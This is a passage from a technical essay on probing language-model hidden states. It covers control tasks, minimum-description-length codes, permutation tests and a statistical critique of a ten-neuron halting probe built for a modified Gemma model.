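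That objection succeeds or fails depending on what the researcher wants to claim. If the goal is only to build a tagger, it doesn't matter whether the tagger stores words. It does matter if the researcher claims that ELMo marks part of speech in its hidden states, because a probe that stores the tags itself needs only the word's identity from ELMo.

By Pimentel and colleagues' own argument, mutual information is also an awkward measure of a model. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, a sentence's hidden states contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would reveal facts only about English, not about the model. They accept this and conclude that researchers should define how *easy* information is to extract.

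"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" proposes control functions as an alternative to control tasks. A control function alters the hidden states and leaves the labels alone. The paper's example replaces each hidden state with a fixed vector for the word, which removes the context. The paper compares BERT, a transformer, with fastText, which uses fixed word vectors, in eleven languages. BERT gave a higher estimate of information about part of speech in only five of them, including a gain of 0.16 bits per word in English. In Turkish the estimated gain was −0.13 bits, although removing context can never add information. The negative figure comes from imperfect training on limited data, so the estimate depends on the probe even when it is the "best possible" one.

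Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task. They write the probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + probe error

where the error is the gap between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. A low loss, they argue, can come from a high I(T; R) or from a low error. This overstates the case, because the error can't be negative. A loss well below H(T) on enough new data always means that the hidden states contain information about the tag. The formula does support a narrower point, that when one layer gives a lower loss than another, the cause may be the probe's error and not the information.

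Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent ways to select probes, a conclusion that Belinkov repeats. Their evidence is weak, because across more than 10,000 probe settings the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They call these correlations high because switching between accuracy and log loss within one criterion gave correlations just as low. Their derivation also assumes that the control labels are independent of the hidden states, but once the researcher has drawn the tags, the hidden state largely identifies the word, and the word determines its tag.

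### Control scores also depend on the model

In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran into the same problem with GPT-2. They trained a short prefix of artificial input vectors that made GPT-2 itself output the tag, instead of training a classifier on its hidden states. They compared this method with a linear probe and a probe with hidden layers, then repeated the comparison on a copy of GPT-2 with its parameters reset to random values.

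Prompting was the least selective method because, on the trained model, it got 74.5% of the random control tags right, against 48.8% for the linear probe. Its results on the randomised copy had suggested that it learns little by itself. There it got only 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than always guessing the most common tag, while the linear probe got 38.8%.

The results on the random tags explain the contradiction. Randomising GPT-2 lowered accuracy on these tags from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the probe with hidden layers, and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe. Fitting the tags therefore depends on the model as well as the probe. The trained model evidently makes words easier to identify, which helps all three methods.

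This contradicts Hewitt and Liang's statement that only the probe itself can learn a control task, but it fits their comparison of ELMo's layers, which relies on random tags being harder to memorise from one layer than from another. Selectivity can still rank different probes on the same hidden states. But when the same probe is used on different hidden states, a difference in selectivity may only mean that words are easier to identify from some than from others.

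### Measuring the effort in bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the random tags but replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that finds a simple pattern shortens the message much more than one that has to store the labels one by one, even if both are equally accurate.

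Their online code works as follows. Alice has the hidden states and the labels, while Bob has only the hidden states.

1. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, its random starting weights and a training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe. With 45 possible tags, each label costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits.
3. Both train a probe on those labels. They follow the same procedure from the same starting weights, so they get identical probes and Alice never has to send the weights.
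4. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block of labels, up to 0.2% of the data. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 0.015 bits at 99% and 6.6 bits at 1%.
5. Both retrain on all the labels sent so far, and Alice encodes the next block. They repeat this at 0.4%, 0.8%, 1.6%, 3.2%, 6.25%, 12.5%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the data.

The total for n labels from K classes, in blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, is

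L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels from t_i + 1 to t_{i+1})

where the sum runs over i from 1 to S − 1, and p_i is the probability from the probe trained on the first t_i labels. Each block is new to the probe that encodes it, so the total adds up a series of held-out tests on growing amounts of training data. A probe that learns early sends most of the labels cheaply.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 true and false statements and sends the first 100 labels at one bit each. If a probe trained on those 100 learns a truth feature and then always gives the correct label a probability of 95%, the other 900 labels take 0.074 bits each, and the total is about 167 bits. If the labels are assigned by coin toss, no probe can predict the next ones better than chance, so the total is about 1,000 bits or more, however well the probe fits the labels it has already received.

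Voita and Titov applied the code to Hewitt and Liang's data, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 is ELMo's embedding layer, which contains no context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code, real tags (kilobits) | Code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

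Sending all the labels without a probe would take about 5,100 kilobits. On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, yet the random tags took nearly twice as many bits to send. Voita and Titov repeated the layer 0 comparison with ten probe settings. The probe was more accurate on the random tags in eight of them, but the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten.

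They got similar results from a second method, the variational code, which explicitly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that don't shorten the total code. After this pruning, the two hidden layers kept between 33 and 75 units each for the real tags and between 137 and 481 for the random ones. Hewitt and Liang had to find a suitable small probe by hand, and Voita's blog post *mdl probes* (2020) points out that a probe tuned to do badly on one control task may not suit other tasks.

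The first ELMo layer has the shorter code for real part-of-speech tags, while the second has the higher selectivity, so codelength doesn't settle which layer represents part of speech better. The first layer is better if word identity is a legitimate clue to a word's tag, but the comparison is much less clear if it is a shortcut. A short code also can't show that a probe has found the intended property, since a probe that detected negation instead of falsehood could compress the labels just as well.

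### When nothing repeats

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of words and are harder to extend to whole sentences. This is because a control task needs inputs that appear in both the training and test data, so that a probe can reuse the labels it memorised. Sentences and questions, unlike words, usually appear only once.

Some recent studies use random labels without this repetition. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gave each question in a benchmark a random answer from A to D and trained probes with five-fold cross-validation, which holds out each question once. If each question contributes one hidden state, no probe can beat 25% on average, however much it memorises, so selectivity is just accuracy on the real labels minus chance. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) has a similar problem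 in part of its work on Pythia, a family of open transformers. For probes that predict numbers such as word-pair probabilities, it draws the random targets for the training and test sets separately, so a lookup learned in training does not help on the test set.

Shuffling the real labels has the same limitation. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 models to sort the evidence available for an answer into three classes. Accuracy was between 69% and 91% with real labels and averaged 33.2% with shuffled ones. This is a useful check that no test labels have leaked into training. But the probes might still be able to separate arbitrary classes, because a probe that had memorised every shuffled training label would also score about a third on new examples. Accuracy on the shuffled *training* labels would have measured this ability.

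Linear probes need control tasks too. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't suit its probes of how models count characters, partly because a single linear layer has the least capacity to memorise. But a linear probe can still memorise a lot. One predicted random tags from ELMo's representations with 71.2% accuracy.

### A probe on chains of thought

In reasoning models, a token's position in the text is another unit that repeats. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) built control tasks around it in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The study used two open transformers, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and 9,120 questions from 25 tasks in arithmetic, logic and other kinds of reasoning.

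Their labels come from an experiment on the model. They ran each question twice, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the answer. They then took the hidden state of one token in the chain of thought and used it to replace the hidden state at the end of the answer-only prompt, in the same layer. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the chain-of-thought state "recovering", and otherwise "failed". They did this for every token in every chain. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

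A linear probe then predicted the label from the hidden state alone. Its mean AUROC over the 25 tasks was 0.836 for Llama and 0.796 for Qwen (chance is 0.5). Scores on individual tasks ranged from 0.71 to 0.92 for Llama and from 0.52 to 0.93 for Qwen.

These figures would mean little if Mehrafarin and Konstas had split the hidden states at random between training and test sets. A chain contains about 200 states, which are strongly correlated, so nearly every test state would have close neighbours from its own chain in the training set. The probe could then act as a lookup by question, identifying the question from the state and returning the most common label in its chain. It would have enough capacity for this, because most tasks have 250 questions, far fewer than the probe has weights.

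They therefore divided the questions into five folds and kept all of a question's states in the same fold. They trained each probe on four folds and used it to predict the labels in the fifth, so its training data included no part of a test question's chain. They also chose the penalty on large weights using only the four training folds.

This rules out a lookup by question, but not one by position. Earlier tokens in a chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could estimate a state's position in the chain and predict the usual success rate there, even on new questions. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two control tasks to measure how much position could contribute.

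The *origin control* assigns each position a random label that stays the same in every chain. For example, the twelfth token might always be labelled as recovering and the thirteenth as failed. The labels are tied to positions, as they were tied to word types in the ELMo control task, so a probe can do well only by identifying the position and recalling its label. Control probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen, which shows that probes can partly recover position from the hidden states. Subtracting these scores from the real probes' scores gives selectivities of 0.221 for Llama and 0.197 for Qwen.

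The *within-position control* shuffles labels between chains at each position, which keeps the real success rate there. If 40 of 200 chains have a recovering state at the twelfth token, 40 still do after shuffling, but they are chosen at random. The only real pattern the probe can use is the trend along the chain. The control scores were only 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen, giving mean selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263.

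The origin control measures how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels for positions. The within-position control measures how much the probe gains from the actual link between position and success, so it is the better test of whether position explains the real scores. Position explains little of them. Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, although the lowest value, 0.042 for Qwen on questions about causes, may be noise because it is smaller than the standard deviation of that probe's AUROC across the folds (0.053).

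The within-position control cannot distinguish a probe that detects which steps in a chain are useful from one that detects easy questions. Shuffling labels between chains also removes any tendency for easy questions to have more recovering states, so either probe could have high selectivity. Comparing states only with others from the same chain would test whether the probe detects more than easy questions.

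Mehrafarin and Konstas also tried to change the model's answers using the difference between the two kinds of state. For each question, they computed a direction from the averages of its own recovering and failed states, and rotated the last hidden state of the answer-only prompt towards it. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Building the directions required the correct answers, so this isn't a method for solving new questions. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, no better than without rotation. The probe had found a pattern that carries over between questions, but the directions that produce correct answers seem mostly specific to each question.

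### Permutation tests

A permutation test also uses random labels, but it measures how often chance alone would produce a score as high as the real one. The researcher shuffles the real labels among the examples, repeats the whole analysis, records the score and does this hundreds or thousands of times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles)

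*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) used 200 shuffles, none of which matched the real score. Counting the real labelling as one of the possible labellings gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. The representations from all five models had this p-value, the lowest possible with 200 shuffles, although their scores differed. It shows that the results are unlikely to be luck, but not how strong they are.

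A control task often needs only one random labelling, because the aim is to measure the probe's score on that labelling. The score can be far above chance when each word or position has a fixed label. In a permutation test, the shuffled scores should centre on chance, and the test uses their spread. The within-position control shuffles real labels, as a permutation test does, but preserves a pattern that a probe can learn, as a control task does.

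A researcher who repeats the analysis on shuffled labels has to repeat every choice that was made by looking at the real labels. *Excess Separability* (2026), which proposes probes for detecting whether a model has already seen a benchmark, reports the best result over all layers and therefore recomputes that maximum for every shuffle. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows how much choosing the best layer can raise a score by chance. Its probes predict whether a model has answered a medical question correctly. With shuffled labels, the mean AUROC over all layers was 0.488, but the best layer reached as much as 0.622 in one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. A researcher who reports the best layer should therefore compare it with the best layer under shuffled labels rather than with the chance value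 of 0.5.

The shuffling must also preserve the dependence between examples. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested each task's probe on the other 24 tasks and found that probes did better on tasks of the same reasoning type. For Llama, the mean AUROC was 0.710 on those tasks and 0.654 on the rest. The 600 scores behind these averages aren't independent, because each task appears in 48 of them, so the researchers shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 tasks rather than the scores. None of 100,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one, for either model.

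A significant result still doesn't show which property the probe detects, because shuffling breaks the link between the labels and *every* property of the examples. If short questions were more often answered correctly, a probe that detected only length would pass the test and fall to chance on shuffled labels. The medical study's shuffled labels therefore don't justify its conclusion that its probe detects correctness and not some spurious structure.

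*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses shuffled labels and also checks whether the wording of the input could explain the probe's accuracy. It trains a second classifier only on the frequencies of three- to five-character strings in the text. If this classifier is as accurate as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the hidden states contain anything beyond the wording.

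## A ten-neuron halting probe and its capacity argument

Training a probe on random labels shows how much it can memorise. A researcher can also try to rule out memorisation by calculating that the probe has too few weights to store its labels. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) uses Cover's theorem to make this argument for a probe with ten hidden neurons that predicts whether further computation will ruin a language model's answer.

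### When extra passes ruin an answer

The State Stream Transformer V2 is a modified version of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. An ordinary transformer sends each token through its layers once. Aviss added a connection that mixes about 3% of each layer's previous output into its current hidden state. The model can therefore run the same token through all 62 layers repeatedly, with slightly different values each time, before it outputs anything. The experiments used one to four passes per token.

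The test questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. When every question got the same number of passes, the model answered 109 correctly with one pass, 93 with two, 94 with three and 85 with four. Of the 109 questions it got right with one pass, it got 36 wrong with four. Only 12 questions went from wrong with one pass to right with four.

Some questions do need more passes. In a separate procedure, Aviss ran every question with one pass, reran the wrongly answered ones with two, and continued up to four. The four stages solved 101, 11, 2 and 7 questions, 121 in total. This procedure uses the correct answers to decide when to stop, so its score is that of a perfect stopping rule. The halting probe is meant to make the same decision from a hidden state alone.

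### The states, the labels and the probe

The probe reads the hidden state of the first token the model generates, a vector of 5,376 coordinates taken after layer 15. It has to predict whether the final answer would go wrong if the model used one more pass on every later token.

Aviss used the label MUST HALT for a state after d passes if the staged procedure had solved the question within d passes but the model got it wrong when every token had d + 1 passes. All other states were labelled SAFE. The first token of each turn supplies a state, and the model often takes several turns to answer because it can write and run Python code. The 121 solved questions supplied 357 states.

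| Passes so far | MUST HALT | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 212 |
| 2 | 4 | 43 |
| 3 | 4 | 17 |
| 4 | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 68 | 289 |

The 68 MUST HALT states come from 48 questions. Some of their labels may reflect a change in batch size rather than the extra pass, because the labels combine two sets of runs that used different batch sizes. Changing the batch size changes the rounding errors, which can change the model's answer. Even with one pass in both sets of runs, the model got 36 of the 198 questions right in only one of them.

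The probe has the same form as the ten-unit probe described at the start, with a smoother function in its hidden layer:

z = v · SiLU(W h + c) + b, where SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x))

The probe has 53,781 parameters: 53,760 weights in W, ten constants in c, ten output weights in v, and b. The model stops when the probe gives MUST HALT a probability above 30%, which happens when z exceeds log(0.3/0.7), about −0.85. Aviss trained the probe for 60 rounds with no penalty on large weights. Training drew equally from both classes, so a typical MUST HALT state came up about four times as often as a typical SAFE one.

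An earlier version of the probe had 64 neurons and 344,193 parameters. Ten of those neurons accounted for 93% of its output, so Aviss trained a new probe with only ten. The new probe got the same number of questions right, and its small size makes the appeal to Cover's theorem possible.

### A score on the training questions

When the probe set the number of passes, the model answered 117 of the 198 questions correctly, compared with 101 with one pass. The probe let the model continue on 16 of the 20 questions that needed more than one pass, and no answer that was correct after one pass became wrong. Aviss reports a p-value of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is the chance that all 16 changes would be improvements if each were equally likely to help or harm.

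The probe was trained on states from every question that the model could solve. The staged procedure had failed on the other 77 questions at every depth, so a stopping rule could hardly have gained anything on them. The score of 117 out of 198 is therefore effectively 117 out of 121 training questions. A lookup table that stored the right number of passes for each question would have scored 121. The p-value is not evidence against a lookup either, since a lookup would also have produced only improvements.

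The 64-neuron version scored between 111 and 119 at each of the eight layers Aviss tried, from layer 3 to layer 29, so a high score on the training questions was easy to get at any of them.

One of the reported breakdowns is also hard to reconcile with the rest. The probe flagged all 60 MUST HALT states after the first pass. Those states must come from at least 40 questions, because the eight later MUST HALT states can account for at most eight of the 48. The model should therefore have stopped after one pass, with a correct answer, on at least 40 questions. Aviss lists only 27 such questions, and 74 on which it stopped after two passes.

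### The argument from Cover's theorem

Aviss accepts that a probe with 53,781 parameters could memorise 48 questions, and uses held-out tests, ablations and a capacity argument to show that it did not. The capacity argument concerns the probe's last step, a linear readout with ten inputs and a constant. By Cover's theorem, such a readout can shatter at most 11 points in general position. The training set has 48 MUST HALT questions, 4.4 times as many, so the readout is too small to have stored an arbitrary answer for each one.

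Aviss notes that the bound strictly applies only to the readout, and that the first layer, with its SiLU function, could in principle add capacity. But Aviss argues that the probe is nearly linear, which limits how much the first layer can add. In an exactly linear probe, each coordinate would have the same influence on the output for every input. Aviss finds a correlation of 0.905 between the weights of the corresponding linear probe and the influence the coordinates actually had on the output for MUST HALT inputs.

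The rest of this section applies Cover's formula and a later theorem to the figures that Aviss reports. This assessment is original reasoning, not a summary of published criticism.

### Forty-eight points of one class

Because the 48 MUST HALT questions all belong to one class, any readout can flag them all if its constant is high enough to flag everything. The hard part is flagging them without also flagging the SAFE states, so the relevant set is all 357 labelled states.

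This correction would make the argument far stronger if the ten inputs had been fixed in advance. With 357 points and 11 weights, a random labelling has about a 10⁻⁸⁸ chance of being separable.

This figure is calculated as if each state's label were an independent coin toss, but states from the same question after the same number of passes always share a label. With one state per question, there would be 121 points and the chance would be about 10⁻²².

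The classes are also unequal in size, which makes separation easier. Dividing the number of separable labellings by the number of ways to choose 68 of the 357 states gives an upper limit of about 10⁻⁵⁵ on the chance that a random labelling with these class sizes is separable. The imbalance therefore wouldn't make memorisation a plausible explanation.

### Inputs learned from the labels

Training adjusted all 53,760 weights in W, which produce the readout's ten inputs, to fit the same 357 labels. Counting only the readout's 11 weights therefore understates how much the probe can memorise, as in the earlier example of searching 4,096 coordinates for ten that separate the training set.

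Near-linearity doesn't restore the bound. If the probe were exactly linear, the two layers would merge:

z = v · (W h + c) + b = (vW) · h + (v · c + b)

If the nearly linear neurons are treated as exactly linear, the probe becomes an ordinary linear probe, a weighted sum of 5,376 coordinates plus a constant. Having only ten neurons doesn't restrict the weights, because vW can be any list of 5,376 numbers. Counting the constant, the probe has 5,377 free weights, about 15 for each of the 357 training states, so it can fit any labelling of those states if they are in general position.

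The correlation is also limited evidence of linearity, because Aviss measured it only on MUST HALT inputs and on the 64-neuron probe, not the ten-neuron probe to which the capacity argument applies. A correlation of 0.905 leaves about 18% of the variance unexplained. Even with a correlation of 1, an exactly linear probe could still have memorised the labels.

### One neuron is enough

*On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) shows that one hidden layer of threshold units can produce any labelling of N points in general position in d dimensions if it has N/d units, rounded up. For 357 states and 5,376 coordinates, N/d is about 0.07, which rounds up to one unit. Ten units would be enough for any labelling of 53,760 such points, about 150 times as many as Aviss had.

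The halting probe uses SiLU in place of a threshold, but a single neuron still suffices:

1. Choose weights w and a constant c so that w · h + c is positive for every MUST HALT state and negative for every SAFE state. Cover's theorem guarantees that such weights exist if the 357 states are in general position.
2. Pass the result through SiLU. Since SiLU(x) always has the same sign as x, every state stays on its side of zero.
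3. Give this neuron an output weight of 1 and the other nine an output weight of 0. Set b to log(0.3/0.7), the halting threshold. Then z exceeds the threshold for the MUST HALT states and for no others.

The same steps work if each label is random. The weights w could be the memorised lookup from the forty-statement example, with one stored direction for each of the 357 states. A ten-neuron probe therefore has ample room for a lookup, though this doesn't show that training produced one.

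The construction depends on the states being linearly independent, or nearly so. States can be independent even when they are very similar, as states from the same question may be. Aviss could check this by putting the 357 states in a matrix, one per row, adding a column of ones and computing the rank of the result. If the rank is 357, a linear probe can fit every possible labelling.

Shuffling the labels between questions and retraining the ten-neuron probe with the same settings would better test what training does. If the probe still flagged nearly all the states now marked MUST HALT, with a similar number of false alarms, memorisation alone could explain its score on the real labels.

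A probe on hidden states with 5,376 coordinates may also need many more than 357 examples to work well on new inputs. *Before the Choice* (2026) trained probes on states of the same width and found substantial overfitting. The score on one of its controls rose from 0.394 with about 218 training examples to 0.621 with 421 and 0.752 with 852. Those probes didn't predict halting, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they make a perfect record on 68 training states less impressive.

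### The probe's 65 false alarms

The probe did not fit its training labels exactly. It flagged all 68 MUST HALT states, but it also flagged 65 of the 289 SAFE ones. A rule that never halted would make 68 errors, only three more than the probe, but they would all be missed warnings rather than false alarms. False alarms usually do no harm, because the model stops on an answer that is already right. Only four questions lost a possible correct answer because the probe stopped too early.

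Cover's formula counts exact fits, so it doesn't apply directly to this result. With fixed inputs, however, a similar calculation would still rule out luck. A readout with 11 weights can divide 357 states in at most 1.6 × 10¹⁹ ways. Take any one division that flags 133 states, as the probe did. If someone placed the 68 MUST HALT labels at random, the chance that all of them would fall among those 133 states is about 4 × 10⁻³⁶. Multiplying the two numbers gives an upper limit of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ on the chance that any such readout would do as well as the probe. (This again treats the states as independent.)

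The limit no longer holds when the inputs are learned. The false alarms also don't show that the probe avoided memorising, because a probe can memorise many of its examples and still get others wrong. If the states are in general position, a single neuron could have fitted every label, so the errors come from the training procedure and the low threshold, not from a lack of capacity. The 64-neuron probe, trained the same way, flagged only 32 SAFE states.

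The perfect record on MUST HALT states is slightly suspicious because some of those labels may be accidents of batch size, which a general feature would not normally predict. It might predict them here, though, because an answer that changes with rounding errors may also be likely to break under an extra pass.

### Designs that would make the bound apply

Cover's theorem would limit this probe to the capacity of 11 weights only if Aviss chose the ten inputs without using the labels that the readout has to fit.

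The simplest way is to draw W at random and leave it untrained. Only the readout's 11 weights would then depend on the labels, and a perfect fit would be overwhelming evidence that the labels are related to the hidden states. A failure would be much weaker evidence that they are unrelated, because ten random directions keep, on average, only about 0.2% of a feature's squared length, so the readout could miss a feature that a full linear probe would find. Using 99 random directions would keep about ten times as much, and the chance of perfectly fitting random labels would still be only about 10⁻¹⁷.

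Principal components, the directions in which the hidden states vary most, may keep more of the feature. Aviss also tested the model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and could compute the components from the first-token states there. The halting labels from GPQA-Diamond would then not influence the probe's inputs. But the states may vary little along the direction that predicts halting, and the leading components would then leave it out.

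*To See or To Please* (2026) uses a similar design to study models that process images and text. Its probe reduces each hidden state to 128 principal components and then applies logistic regression. A control used 1,000 states with random labels. Each of its five training sets contained 800 states, and the probe had 129 free weights. The chance that a linear readout of this size could perfectly fit the random labels in a training set is about 10⁻⁸⁹.

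With real labels, which recorded whether the model had received the image, the probe's held-out accuracy peaked at 99% or more. With random labels, it averaged between 47.8% and 48.6% in the three models tested. As with the shuffled labels discussed earlier, a held-out score near chance doesn't rule out memorising. In this design, the small number of label-free inputs limits memorising.

Aviss could also keep the learned inputs and split the questions in half, training the ten neurons on the first half, then freezing them and training a new readout on the second. All states from a question would have to stay in the same half, or the neurons could carry over what they had memorised about it. With 60 questions in the second half and one state from each, a readout would perfectly fit random labels about once in seven million attempts. However, only about 24 MUST HALT questions would remain for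 training the neurons, which may be too few for them to learn a feature even if one exists.

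## The halting probe's leave-one-out test and input ablations

Cover's count can't rule out that the halting probe is a memorised lookup, so evidence that it generalises has to come from questions outside its training set. Aviss tested the probe on such questions, and also switched off parts of the trained probe to find out which inputs it uses.

### Retraining without one question

A leave-one-out test retrains a probe once for each item, with that item removed, and then tests the new probe on the removed item. Aviss did this for each of the 48 MUST HALT questions:

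1. Remove every state that belongs to the question.
2. Train a new ten-neuron probe from scratch on the remaining states, with the same settings and random seed.
3. Run the benchmark with the new probe and record whether it classifies the removed question correctly.

The retrained probes got 29 of the 48 questions right, or 60%. The 64-neuron version also got 29.

Removing all of a question's states was the right choice, because splitting related examples between the training and test sets can distort a probe's accuracy. The dataset in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) contains pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe's held-out accuracy was 24.4%, far below chance. Keeping pairs together raised it to 56% at the same layer. Halting states from the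 same question usually share a label, so splitting them would have inflated the score instead.

A 60% detection rate may be too low for the probe to be useful. The score of 117 out of 198 came from a probe that caught every MUST HALT state. If the probe missed 19 of the 48 questions and the extra pass ruined those answers, it would score about 98, compared with 101 for one pass per question, even if it kept all 16 gains elsewhere. A few of the 19 might recover on a later pass, but on new questions the probe may do no better than a model that never takes a second pass.

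### The binomial test

A probe that had only memorised its training examples would still flag some new questions by accident. Aviss estimates this accidental rate using the probe trained on all the data, which flagged 133 of the 357 states, or 37.3%. The binomial test then assumes that each of the 48 removed questions independently has a 37.3% chance of being flagged by accident.

Such a coin gives 17.9 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(48 × 0.373 × 0.627), or about 3.35. The observed 29 is 3.3 standard deviations above the average. The exact chance of k heads is

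P(k) = (48 choose k) × 0.373^k × 0.627^(48−k)

where the first factor counts the ways to choose which k questions succeed. This gives 0.00060 for 29 heads, 0.00023 for 30, 0.00008 for 31 and 0.00003 for all higher numbers together. Their sum is the p-value, 0.00094.

The calculation is correct, but it relies on the assumptions that a memorising probe would flag 37.3% of unseen MUST HALT questions and that the 48 outcomes are independent.

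### How often would a lookup succeed by luck?

The 37.3% flag rate is for states that were in the training set. Of the 133 flags, 68 fell on states the probe was trained to flag. The other 65 fell on the 289 SAFE states, a rate of 22.5%. Using 22.5% as the chance rate would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. But the probe was also trained not to flag the SAFE states, so 22.5% is probably too low for unseen ones. Neither figure measures how often a retrained probe flags an unseen question about which it has no information.

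That rate could be much higher than 37.3%. Training drew equally from both classes, so a probe with no information about a state should give MUST HALT a probability of about 50%, and the model stops at anything above 30%. Suppose the outputs for unfamiliar states are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3.5, about the spread that Aviss reports for SAFE states. About 60% of them would exceed the halting threshold of −0.85, as many as the retrained probes flagged. A real lookup might behave differently, but the result stops being significant at the 5% level once the chance rate reaches about 48%.

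Of the 121 solved questions, 73 have no MUST HALT state, and the leave-one-out test never held out any of them. The probe's false alarm rate on new questions is therefore unknown, and a probe that flagged everything would have scored 48 out of 48. The obvious remedy is to hold out these SAFE questions too. If the retrained probes flagged 27 of the 73 (37%), the difference from the 60% flagged among MUST HALT questions would have a p-value of about 0.01. If they flagged 44 (60%), the probes would have shown no ability to tell the two kinds of question apart.

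The probe could also be using the number of passes as a cue. MUST HALT states make up 22% of all states after the first pass, compared with 9% after later passes. The hidden state probably indicates which pass it comes from, because a second pass changes it sharply. On average, only 63.5% of the 1,024 largest coordinates at the first token remain among the largest after another pass. A probe that had learned only to flag states more often after the first pass than after later ones would beat the overall chance rate on this test.

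This could explain only a limited amount. Eight of the ten-neuron probe's 133 flags were on later MUST HALT states, so it flagged at most 125 of the 272 first-pass states, or 46%. A chance rate of 46% gives a p-value of about 0.03.

Aviss also measures the chance rate per state but counts successes per question, and some questions have several states. For a question with two independent states, a chance rate of 37.3% per state would become 61% per question if flagging either state counted as success, or 14% if both had to be flagged. Aviss doesn't define a correct classification for such questions, so it is unclear whether the per-state rate overstates or understates the chance rate per question.

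Finally, the test treats the chance rate as exact, although it is an estimate. This kind of assumption mattered in *Excess Separability*, where the p-value of the one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 after the analysis allowed for uncertainty in the baseline it had subtracted.

### A chance rate that doesn't match

For the 64-neuron probe, Aviss gives a chance rate of 42.1% and a p-value of 0.008. But the same probe flagged 68 MUST HALT states and 32 SAFE ones, or 100 of 357, which implies a chance rate of 28.0%. No whole number of the 357 states gives 42.1%, since 150 is 42.0% and 151 is 42.3%. The figure may come from a different set of states.

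A chance rate of 28.0% would lower the p-value to about 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the discrepancy doesn't favour Aviss's conclusion. But the test is sensitive to the chance rate, since the two rates give p-values that differ by a factor of nearly 3,000 for the same 29 successes in 48 attempts.

### Forty-eight probes that are nearly the same

The 48 outcomes aren't independent either. Any two retrained probes use the same random seed and share 119 of their 120 training questions. If one flags a certain kind of unfamiliar state by chance, the others probably will too, so lucky successes come in groups. An average correlation of only 0.05 between outcomes would raise the standard deviation from 3.35 to about 6.1 and the p-value to about 0.04.

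Dependence can also make a binomial test too cautious. *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, which studies classifiers for brain scans, applied the test to 1,000 datasets that contained no real effect. The test should have given about 50 false positives but gave none. However, it greatly overstated significance when each block of data was tested ten times and every repeat was counted as a new observation.

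The problem is common in other fields. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 210 studies that compared models by cross-validation. All but six used tests that assume independent results. In simulations with ten folds, the two most popular of these tests found a difference between equally good models about 19% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

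Leave-one-out tests can also be biased against the classifier. Removing a positive example slightly lowers the share of positives in the training set, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer for that example. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) found that logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23 on random data, where chance is 0.5. The halting probe should largely avoid this bias because its training always draws equally from the two classes, so there is little reason to think the bias made the result of 29 out of 48 too low.

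### Choosing among layers

Aviss chose layer 15 after trying eight layers with the 64-neuron probe, and reports leave-one-out results for four of them.

| Layer | Correct answers out of 198 | Right answers ruined | Held-out successes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 113 | 2 | 33 of 45 (73%) | 0.114 |
| 15 | 117 | 0 | 29 of 48 (60%) | 0.008 |
| 20 | 119 | 1 | 21 of 48 (44%) | 0.331 |
| 29 | 119 | 0 | 22 of 48 (46%) | 0.233 |

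Layer 15 was the shallowest layer where the probe ruined no right answers and the leave-one-out p-value was below 0.05. The p-value therefore helped select the layer and was then used as evidence for the probe at that layer.

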